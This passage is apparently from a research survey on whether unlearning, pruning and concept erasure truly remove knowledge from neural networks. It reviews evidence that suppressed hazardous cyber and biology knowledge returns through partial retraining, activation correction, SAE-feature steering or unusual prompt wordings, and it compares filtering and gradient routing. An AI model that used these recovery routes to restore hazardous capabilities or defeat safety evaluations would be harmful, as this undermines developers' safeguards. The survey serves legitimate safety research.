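This is the comparison of two averages described earlier, except that a neuron also gets a high score if it is less active on location names. The researchers set the weights of the top-scoring half of all neurons to zero, then trained the pruned model on the same task again. The table gives F1 scores for names of every kind. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds.

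| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability after ablation but regained almost all of it within two epochs of retraining. On location names alone, in a single run, its score fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and then recovered to 0.941.

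The pruning was not selective. DistilBERT became about as bad at names in general as at location names, so the experiment is closer to damaging a network and letting it recover than to removing one concept. In DistilGPT2, pruning the location neurons did less harm than pruning random ones. Lo and colleagues say they would expect this, because random neurons are unlikely to capture coherent concepts that the task needs. This reasoning seems backwards, since removing neurons that the task doesn't need should do less harm.

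The retraining data contained thousands of labelled location names, so the models could have learned the concept from scratch. The recovery wasn't obviously faster than ordinary learning either, because the intact models had trained for only three epochs. The experiment is good evidence that pruning doesn't stop a model from acquiring a concept again, but it doesn't show whether any of the old knowledge remained after pruning.

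### Where the concept reappeared

Lo and colleagues tracked the concept with two measures, one of which was *concept saliency*, based on a neuron's rank. They sorted all the neurons by the score above, divided the list into groups of 100, and gave the top group a saliency of 1 and lower groups proportionally less. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons with saliency above 0.5 fell from 22% before pruning to 9% after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. These shares are adjusted for the number of neurons left in each layer. In GPT-2, the salient neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers.

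Saliency is a rank, so a neuron's saliency can rise without any relearning. If four neurons have scores of 9, 7, 3 and 1, pruning the first two moves the third to the top, even if its behaviour hasn't changed. The DistilGPT2 results are also hard to use, because the last layer holds 26% of the unpruned model's salient neurons according to one table and 7% according to another.

The words that activate individual neurons are better evidence. One surviving DistilBERT neuron had responded most strongly to surnames such as Wilcox, Navarro and Peterson. After two epochs of retraining, the words that activated it most included Congo, Delhi and Hague.

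*Concept similarity* compares a neuron's meaning before pruning with its meaning after retraining. Lo and colleagues listed the five words that most activated the neuron at each stage. They then turned the words into vectors, averaged each list, and took the cosine similarity of the two averages. They treated a value above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

In DistilBERT, the neurons that ranked high for location names after retraining tended to have high similarity between their old and new meanings, so they probably had something to do with places already. Lo and colleagues call such neurons "primed". For example, one had "Egyptian" and "Bronze" among its top words before pruning. After two epochs its list included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight epochs "Bronze" was back alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian", so the neuron had taken on location names without losing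 its earlier meaning.

The evidence for priming is mixed. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had a similarity above 0.5 whether or not they ranked high for the concept. When Lo and colleagues repeated the DistilBERT experiment with the names of people, average similarity fell from 0.93 in the first layer to 0.04 in the last. But the last two layers ranked highest for people's names after retraining, so the concept was strongest where neurons' meanings had changed most. Primed neurons could still matter within a layer. Lo and colleagues claim only that pruned concepts tend to move to neurons with similar earlier meanings. If they are right, a developer could not prevent this in advance without also deleting neurons for related concepts.

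A concept can return to its original units if they are still available. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), researchers trained a language model on corrupted data to disrupt how it performed a number-comparison task, then trained it on the original data for three epochs. The attention heads and MLP blocks that originally performed the task resumed their roles.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

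To test whether unlearned knowledge is still in a model's weights, researchers need to retrain the model on data from which it can't relearn that knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used independent facts, such as the years of historical events, where knowing one is little help in guessing another. They made a model unlearn a set of these facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth.

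If an ablated model is retrained on some of the facts it was meant to lose and can then answer questions about the others, the answers must have come from its weights, because the retraining data can't have supplied them. The retraining presumably reverses a suppression that covered all the facts. Deeb and Roger used randomly generated birthdays for invented people to check whether training on some facts helps a model answer questions about the others. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays was trained on four-fifths of them and got at most 31.2% of the rest right, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

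They report a recovery rate:

R = (unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining)

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three kinds of knowledge from its original training: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and a method that raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearned model that lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set.

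The formula doesn't correct for guessing, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge the model recovers. If the original model scores 60% and guessing gives 25%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%, or about four-fifths of the original advantage over guessing, so the model would still have most of the knowledge.

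On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%. Retraining still restored much of the forgotten material, so weak unlearning doesn't explain the result either.

The results were different for the invented birthdays, which the team had to teach the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, close to what we would expect from a model that had never seen the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but the result suggests that methods may look more robust on benchmarks built on invented people, such as TOFU, than on knowledge from a model's original training.

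A low recovery rate also doesn't prove removal. If a method suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not restore the others. To try the test on harder cases, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still held the knowledge. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right, then changed only the second half to suppress some birthdays while keeping others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. They note that this artificial case may not resemble how suppression arises in practice.

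### Editing features in the weights of larger models

None of Deeb and Roger's methods ablates chosen units. PISCES, from *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025), comes closer. It uses an SAE to find which of the fixed vectors that MLP neurons add to the running sum contain features for the target concept. It then sets those features to negative values and writes the edited vectors back into the model. This changes the weights, unlike a clamp.

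The team erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium, from Gemma-2-2B-IT and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained each model on text about the erased concept, leaving out any passage that contained an answer to a test question. The figures show accuracy on questions about the concept, as a percentage of the unedited model's accuracy.

| Method | Gemma, erased | Gemma, retrained | Llama, erased | Llama, retrained |
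|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 65.4 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 93.2 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 103.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 102.3 |

ELM trains small add-on matrices to change the model's outputs, and MEMIT rewrites many facts at once in the MLP layers. On Llama, PISCES and RMU erased the concepts about equally well, but much more of PISCES's effect remained after retraining. On Gemma, MEMIT did about as well as PISCES, but it had also cut the model's MMLU score to 57% of its original value, and that damage may have made it harder for the model to relearn anything.

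This is the best evidence here that choosing the right units makes suppression last longer. But half to two-thirds of the original accuracy came back, which suggests that the knowledge was also stored elsewhere. Gur-Arieh and colleagues edited only MLP weights, and they note that attention heads may also store knowledge and that their SAEs don't capture every concept.

Some of the recovery could also be new learning from the retraining text. Text about Harry Potter can make an answer easier to infer even when it doesn't state the answer, and the team had no comparison model that had never learned about Harry Potter.

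### Recovery without any forgotten examples

Forgotten material can also return when the retraining data includes none of it. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied this with ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tried to make the classifier forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The pictures had to be unusual because a classifier can recognise a typical picture of an aeroplane even if it never trained on it.

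The models were small enough for the team to train another one from scratch without the 500 pictures. This reference model classified just under half of them correctly. After unlearning, several models also scored around 50%, which would normally count as success. The team then trained all the models further on only the retained pictures. The reference model's score on the 500 pictures stayed the same, while the scores of several unlearned models rose to nearly 100%.

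The reference model had the same further training, so the retained pictures alone could not have taught the right answers. The unlearned models must have kept something from the forgotten pictures. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the effect was smaller but in the same direction. Further training raised accuracy from 86% to 93% in the model unlearned with SCRUB, one of the unlearning methods, while the reference model's accuracy fell from 68% to 64%.

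The team retrained the reference model too, which matters for the comparison. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that in models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, even a model trained without the forgotten facts recovers under further training. Comparing an unlearned model with a reference model that was not retrained would then overstate how much knowledge had survived.

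Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearning methods resisted relearning better when they moved the weights further from their original values. One of their own methods adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retained pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures was 46% after this treatment and rose only to 59% with further training. But the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

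If resistance to retraining depends on how far an edit moves the weights, the precision that makes selective ablation attractive also makes it easier to reverse, because zeroing a few neurons leaves almost every weight unchanged. But Boglioni and colleagues' results on planted knowledge suggest that location also matters, because fewer forgotten email addresses returned after an edit to the right weights than after the less accurate edits.

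*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models, which regained forgotten text after fine-tuning on harmless data that didn't contain it. The paper finds that similar sentence structure in the forgotten text and the new data matters more than a shared topic, which earlier work had given as the cause. A company could therefore bring back forgotten material by accident, even with training data on a mostly unrelated topic. *When Forgotten Facts Return* cites the same kind of failure in diffusion models, where fine-tuning on other concepts brings back an erased one.

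### Comparing pruning with unlearning by fine-tuning

In all of these experiments, a test straight after the change made the loss look more lasting than it was. The recoveries reported by Deeb and Roger and by Siddiqui and colleagues are strong evidence that the information survived in the weights, because the training data could not have supplied the answers. The recovery reported by Lo and colleagues is weaker evidence, since the model could have learned the answers from the new data.

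Researchers can tell new learning from old traces in a case like Lo and colleagues' by comparing how fast models learn. *Lost but not erased* (2026) did this with speech models that had learned some German before being trained only on French. These models relearned German faster than models with no earlier German training learned it. The advantage shrank most when the earliest layers were replaced with those of a model that had never been trained on German, which suggests that the traces were mainly in those layers. A similar test for Lo and colleagues would be to prune a model before it learned to mark names, then see whether it learned the task more slowly than their pruned models relearned it.

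Pruning might be more durable than fine-tuning because further training can reverse the weight changes made by RMU and similar methods, whereas other parts of the model have to replace a deleted neuron's contribution. PISCES's lead over RMU fits that idea, although PISCES reverses features in the weights and doesn't delete whole neurons. DistilBERT's quick recovery suggests that deletion alone may not last when the training data contains the concept.

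There is little evidence on whether a model's size affects how much retraining undoes these methods. PISCES, RMU and the other methods all lost more of their effect on the 8-billion-parameter Llama than on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, but those models come from different families, and the uncertainty ranges for PISCES overlap. Lo and colleagues used far smaller models and a much narrower task. None of these experiments deleted whole neurons from a large model and then retrained it on independent facts, which would be the most direct test of whether ablation removes hazardous knowledge.

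## Telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

Retraining can reveal that a model still has knowledge it seemed to have lost, but retraining also changes the model being tested, and the result depends on the retraining data. Researchers can also test a model without changing its weights by scoring its answers differently, reading its activations, or comparing it with a model that was never trained on the material.

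### What a low score leaves open

When the WMDP benchmark came out in 2024, its makers treated a low score as a sign that the knowledge was gone. Li and colleagues wrote that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", citing near-chance scores and failed attempts to extract the knowledge with unusual prompts. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, similarly said in TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge* that a sufficiently low score makes it "very likely" that a system is safe.

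But answering a multiple-choice question requires more than knowledge. The model has to read the question, work out which option is right, match it to its letter and output that letter. A fault at any of these steps can lower the score to 25%.

How far a low score should change anyone's mind depends on how often hidden knowledge would produce the same score:

(odds of removal after the test) = (odds before) × P(low score | removed) / P(low score | hidden)

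Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a method removed the knowledge and an 80% chance that it hid the knowledge. If removal produces a low score 95% of the time and hiding does so 90% of the time, a low score raises the chance of removal from 20% to only 21%. The 90% is invented, but a high figure is reasonable because researchers develop and tune unlearning methods to get low scores. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a score of 25% on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions is precise to about two percentage points either way.

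### Ranking whole answers

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried a test that should give different results for hidden and removed knowledge. They examined publicly released models (23, according to the news site Infobae) that other researchers had unlearned using WMDP's cybersecurity material. The models' accuracy on the standard test had fallen towards chance, while their general performance held up.

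Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. A language model assigns a probability to a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) · P(t₂ | question, t₁) · …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the answer's tokens. If a model no longer outputs the right letter but still finds the right answer the most probable of the four, something in it still favours that answer.

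In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Guessing would put it first on about a quarter of them. A model never trained on the subject might do better than guessing, because some right answers can probably be identified from their wording alone, but getting most of them right is a high score for a model whose knowledge was supposedly removed.

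The study did not test whether the 14 models could help somebody carry out a cyberattack. It also doesn't show that the other nine lost the knowledge. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports that in models unlearned with K-FADE and with CUT, the forerunner of RMU, the right answer ranked first on 32% to 47% of questions. If these are the same questions, the models would be among the nine. Unlearning had shifted their activations on cybersecurity text in one common direction. When Shone and Dunlap cancelled that shift, the share rose to between 72% and 84%. Most of the answers that seemed lost had therefore been hidden from the ranking test too.

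### Drowned answers and late suppression

Shone and Dunlap found two ways in which unlearning had lowered the scores. The methods that did best on the standard test behave like a backdoor, a hidden response set off by a particular trigger, in this case text about cybersecurity. After unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on such text and stay weak on other text. Their contribution to the activations overwhelms the computation of the answer.

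An invented example shows how this can happen without losing information. Suppose an activation has length 10, and the part of it favouring the right answer has length 3. The overactive neurons add a vector of length 100 at right angles to both. Layer normalisation then rescales the sum to a fixed length, and the answer's share of that length falls from 30% to 3%. Later layers receive a signal a tenth as strong as the one they learned to use, but subtracting the added vector would restore it completely.

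The mechanism matches Arditi and Chughtai's account of RMU in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*.

Four other methods left a different pattern, in which the right answer seems to form in the middle layers and then be suppressed in the last ones. These methods are gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set; NPO and SimNPO, which are more restrained versions of it; and TAR, which was designed to withstand further training. 新智元 reports that neurons already active on every kind of text became 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times more active with TAR. As one would expect with such neurons, the damage also spread to ordinary text.

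In some of the 23 models, undoing the changes to a small group of neurons brought back suppressed answers, while doing the same for randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

Researchers track how a model forms an answer by converting a middle layer's activations into scores for possible next words, roughly as the model does after its last layer. The invented figures below show the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score at each stage.

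| Model | Middle layers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 5 |
| Late suppression | 3 | −1 |
| Drowned computation | 0 | 0 |
| Never learned the answer | 0 | 0 |

Reading the activations exposes suppression in the later layers. It may not distinguish disrupted computation from missing knowledge, because if the disruption starts early enough, the model never computes the answer, even though the weights that would have produced it can still be intact. This is another reason not to read too much into the near-chance probe accuracy for RMU in the WMDP paper.

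A positive probe result is more informative than a negative one. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that used probing to find leftover knowledge in models whose answers had been suppressed. The studies also report that models that reason step by step are especially likely to reveal this knowledge in their intermediate steps.

Infobae also reports that Shone and Dunlap suggest a technique that truly erased the information might do badly on today's tests. This is probably because the tests cover more of a subject than the text an unlearning method is trained to forget. Deleting only the facts in that text would leave the model able to answer many of the questions. Disrupting the model's computation whenever the input is about cybersecurity lowers its score on all of them, including questions about facts that weren't in the text.

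### From fine-tuned models to ablated ones

All 23 models had unlearned through fine-tuning rather than ablation, so the figure of 14 in 23 does not estimate how often ablation hides knowledge. Fine-tuning may be unusually prone to hiding it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) quotes Jain and colleagues' account that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of a model's capabilities, creating the illusion that the capabilities themselves have changed.

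Zeroing a neuron can't make it fire 20 times more strongly, so plain ablation shouldn't overwhelm a computation in quite this way. A closer match is a strong clamp such as Refusal Clamp, which also uses the subject of the text to trigger a very large disturbance. Late suppression has a counterpart in the toy network, where the early layer still wrote the fact after the tester ablated both language neurons.

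The doubt about scoring applies fully to SAE edits on hazardous knowledge, because most of the evidence for them consists of standard WMDP scores. Ranking the full answers as well would take little extra work.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the same researchers did switch neurons off (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 新智元. The probability of the right answer's first token fell gradually as they removed more neurons. When they intervened on the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer.

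That answer is wrong but not random. The model had lost what distinguishes the two writers but kept the clue that the author was Latin American. If a multiple-choice question offered García Márquez, Tolstoy, Austen and Dickens, the ablated model would probably still rank García Márquez first, even though it could no longer produce his name without being shown the options. Ranking can therefore overstate what a model could tell a user, particularly when the wrong options are easy to rule out.

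### A model that never saw the material

Researchers can correct for both problems with ranking, guessable wording and easily excluded options, by giving the test to a model that never saw the material and using its score as the baseline. Training such a model is easy for a small image classifier, as in the experiment with unusual aeroplanes, but for a large language model it means repeating the most expensive part of development.

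In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed it from the training data, and trained models from scratch on what was left. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to the random-guessing baseline.

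The natural reading is that the filtered model kept about two-thirds of the original model's lead over guessing. If the original had scored 60% on a four-option test, the filtered model would still score about 48%. The filter may have missed some documents, but a model can also infer facts from related ones. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* raises such inference as an obstacle to filtering, because removing enough data to stop a large model from guessing forbidden facts may also harm its performance on neighbouring tasks.

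A score of 25% may therefore be too low. If a model trained without the material scores 48% and an unlearned model scores 25%, something in the unlearned model is preventing it from using general knowledge it should have kept. This helps a developer who wants to block answers, but it is evidence against the claim that the method removed the knowledge.

A model that matches the reference model on one test may still hold the knowledge, since two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Matching on more kinds of test, including answer ranking and activations, is stronger evidence that the knowledge was removed.

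### An audit of erased image concepts

Researchers who can't train a reference model usually still have the original, unedited one. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a procedure they call SAE-Audit to compare the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 with edited versions, covering 13 concepts and six methods of erasing them.

The team first confirmed that the original model drew a concept and that the edited one did not. They compared pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", to find SAE features that responded to the concept in the original model and responded less after the edit. They then gave the edited model a signal built from a few dozen of those features and used a detector to check whether the concept came back. They left the weights and prompts unchanged. They also kept the signal fixed across prompts and tested it on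 scenes they had not used to build it.

As a control, a second signal assigned the same values, in shuffled order, to an equal number of other, random features. The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector found the concept, first with the selected features and then with the random ones. ESD-x fine-tunes the cross-attention layers, which UCE also edits, and ESD-u fine-tunes the other layers.

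| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 76 / 0 |
| Bicycle | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Fire hydrant | 69 / 0 | 18 / 0 | 92 / 4 |
| Nudity | 71 / 6 | 48 / 0 | 59 / 5 |
| Seurat's style | 94 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 78 / 0 |
| Van Gogh's style | 12 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 0 |
| Monet's style | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Pikachu | 9 / 3 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The results with random features show that the concepts did not return just because the network was disturbed. This control was needed because random features can also restore a concept. In one case not in the table, where the SDErasure method had been used to erase bicycles, random features brought them back in 44% of images, compared with 81% for the selected features.

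The team calls these results exploratory. For each entry, they tried two ways of choosing where to add the signal and reported the one that did better on the test images. Choosing the better result this way inflates the figures somewhat, but it can hardly explain the difference between 0% and 76%.

It is harder to tell whether the edited model still had the concept, because the signal came from a model that certainly did. The team notes that the signal itself may have supplied the content, and some outputs showed only a texture or a part of the object. But the same signal went to every position in the picture, whatever the scene, so it could not have specified where the cat's head and legs belong. When whole, well-formed cats appeared in new scenes, the edited model must have supplied much of the drawing. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) similarly found that image models could still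 generate high-quality pictures of concepts that earlier edits had supposedly erased.

ESD-x and ESD-u share a training objective but change different layers. Cats and fire hydrants reappeared much less often after ESD-u than after ESD-x, which edits cross-attention. Editing cross-attention may mostly stop the prompt from triggering a concept while leaving the model able to draw it. Bicycles were an exception and reappeared every time after both methods.

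The low figures for most styles and for Pikachu aren't evidence of removal, because they cover only one kind of signal at the strengths tested. Monet's style was also a poor test case, since the detector recognised it in only 47% of the original model's images.

### When random directions do nearly as well

Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, used random controls on the suppression itself. They studied LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked text and fills in the words over many steps, whereas most language models write from left to right.

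The model was trained to shrink its activations along the directions of 64 SAE features at each of three layers. These were the features most active on cybersecurity text compared with general text. One control used 64 random features from the same SAE, and another used 64 random directions unrelated to the SAE. The training was otherwise the same.

| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
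|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Selected SAE features | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Editing the selected SAE features lowered the cybersecurity score by 16.2 points, to close to chance, and the MMLU score by about four points. But editing random SAE features, as a control, lowered the cybersecurity score by 12.8 points, 79% as much. The selected features weren't more selective either. Editing them lowered the cybersecurity score by 3.8 points for each point lost on MMLU, compared with 4.4 for both kinds of random direction. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the strongest edit, because scores can't fall much below 25%.

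The written answers were worse than the scores suggest. Seo and Kim gave the edited models 100 cybersecurity prompts. The model with the selected features suppressed returned an empty response to 91 of them, and the model with random directions suppressed did so for 90. A multiple-choice test can miss this failure because scoring the listed options produces a result even for a model that would write nothing.

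Averaged over three training runs, a much weaker edit lowered the cybersecurity score from 43.0% to 41.2% with the selected features, 41.1% with random directions, and 42.5% with random SAE features. Seo and Kim also chose different features for the early, middle and late steps of writing, hoping this would work better. The features most tied to cybersecurity changed from step to step, but matching the edit to them brought no clear benefit.

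### How much a clean test proves

A developer may not need removal and may only want to know how often the restricted content will get through. Suppose that a tester tries 100 prompts and the content never appears. If each prompt independently has a probability p of producing it, a clean run has probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves

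(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.03. A model that fails 3% of the time would pass such a test about one time in twenty. At that rate, a million requests would produce about 30,000 failures.

For larger tests the limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of prompts:

| Prompts without a failure | Failure rate not ruled out | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
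| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. They hold only if the tester recognises every failure. If a classifier misses a fifth of them, the 3% limit rises to 3.7%.

The prompts must also be independent, and test prompts often aren't. If the 100 prompts are ten requests, each worded ten ways, and all ten wordings of a request always succeed or fail together, the tester has made only ten observations. The failure rate could then be as high as 26%.

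The calculation also applies only to requests like those in the test. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which a model could appear to have forgotten something on standard tests, but not when the questions were changed or strategic prompts were used.

Suppose 99% of requests use ordinary wording and never produce the content, while 1% use an unusual wording that produces it half the time. The overall failure rate is 0.5%, and a random sample of 100 requests has a 61% chance of showing no failures. But a person who wants the content and has found the unusual wording will use it every time, and will get the content in half of their requests.

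## Removable parts built in during training, and their limits

The tests described so far were run on models that had already learned the restricted material. A developer can also act earlier, by leaving the material out of the training data or by choosing before training which weights will store it. A developer who chooses the weights doesn't have to search for them later.

### Leaving the material out

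All other methods in this area are measured against data filtering, because a model can't contain hidden knowledge of something it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents that touched on hazardous biology. A keyword list flagged 8% to 9% of the documents. One version of the filter dropped all of these, while a milder version used a classifier in the last phase of training to let about half of them back in.

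The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the safeguards added after training, but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

The same work found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. A model can use this shortcut without knowing any biology, which is another reason to be suspicious of unlearned models that score near 25%.

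The filtering test that Chen and colleagues ran at Anthropic had a smaller effect. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is the one-third loss mentioned earlier when measured against the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on harmless tests did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge, and Chen and colleagues left retraining for later work. They also had a second, much larger classifier check the documents the first one flagged. It had done best on invented test documents, but in training the combination slightly raised the hazardous score.

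Labelling is the weak point of filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous text, but only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous. A higher threshold for flagging text would keep more harmless science in the training data, but also more hazardous text. Filtering also produces a model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants to offer virology only to a vetted laboratory has to train two models.

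### Choosing where the model learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, keep the restricted text in the training data and control which weights learn from it. In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token, a backward pass works out how each weight affected the error, and every weight changes a little. Gradient routing alters this procedure:

1. Set aside some units in the network, such as extra neurons in the MLP blocks.
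2. Label some of the restricted text.
3. On labelled text, let the whole network make the prediction, but let only the set-aside units learn from the error.
4. On all other text, train as usual.
5. After training, delete the set-aside units.

A mask takes care of step 3. If a is a unit's activity, the layer passes on

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The sum is always a, so the prediction doesn't change. If m is 1, the error signal flows back through the unit as usual, and if m is 0, no signal gets through. On labelled text, the developer sets m to 0 for the shared units in the chosen layers. Boglioni and colleagues used a similar restriction to plant facts in known weights, though they did it to test localisation methods.

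In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They deleted the added neurons, then briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage. When every forest story was labeled, a model trained on filtered data resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did about as well as RMU once the team corrected for its general loss of quality. When some labels were missing, gradient routing beat filtering, though its predictions on the other stories got worse.

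The team then tried virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They labelled only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first harmed ordinary web text more than hazardous biology text, raising the model's loss by 1.94 and 1.69 respectively. After a short repair on web text and some retraining on two hazardous biology documents, the increases were 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on hazardous biology, which means the probability of the correct next token was about 3% and 17% lower. The effect is selective but modest, and retraining on two documents is a mild test. The effect was nearly as large when the team left the 20 labelled tokens out of the score, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

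Sparse Concept Anchoring pulls a few labelled examples of a concept towards a direction chosen before training, so the developer knows which part of the representation to delete. It has only been tried at small scale.

### Why unlabelled text ends up in the same place

Gradient routing can beat filtering when some virology text is unlabelled, even though the shared weights can still learn from that text and deleting the module doesn't remove what they learn. Cloud and colleagues explain this by *absorption*. Training on the labelled text creates useful virology features in the module. These features are also active on unlabelled virology text, where they already make good predictions, so less error is left for the shared weights to learn from.

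As a toy example, suppose a model's command of a virology fact is s + m, where s comes from the shared weights and m from the module. Both start at 0, and learning stops when their sum reaches 1. Each labelled passage raises m by a small amount, and each unlabelled passage raises s and m equally. If the two kinds alternate, m grows about twice as fast as s.

| Training method | Shared weights, s | Module, m | Left after deletion |
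|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | no module | 1 |
| Filtering, half the text labelled | 1 | no module | 1 |
| Gradient routing, half the text labelled | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Gradient routing, all the text labelled | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Filtering fails completely here because the model can learn the fact from the unlabelled half alone. Real filtering works better, since a model trained on less text about a subject usually knows less about it.

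Real networks may also absorb more than the toy model. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit that feeds it, so once the module's neurons respond strongly to virology, their outgoing weights receive larger updates from any virology text, labelled or not. This happens only if the module is running when the text is processed. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in DEMix, an older design that runs only one module per layer at a time. In that design, unlabelled virology text would go to the general module, so everything learned from it would be stored there.

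They saw related effects in a model with 303 million parameters, where they routed the token "California" to one number in the activations. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those tokens there. This supports the idea that a narrow label can capture a broader concept, but it also means that a developer who deleted "California" would remove some of what the model knows about Oregon.

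### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The earlier method blocked the error signal in a few layers, which still allowed labelled text to change some of the shared weights. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and then sets those of the shared weights to zero. It sorts the training data into three groups:

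| Text | Prediction uses | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled restricted | the whole network | set-aside weights only |
| Labelled harmless | shared weights only | shared weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | the whole network | all weights |

The second row addresses the damage seen in the virology experiment. Deleting the set-aside weights should disturb the network less because it regularly trains without them.

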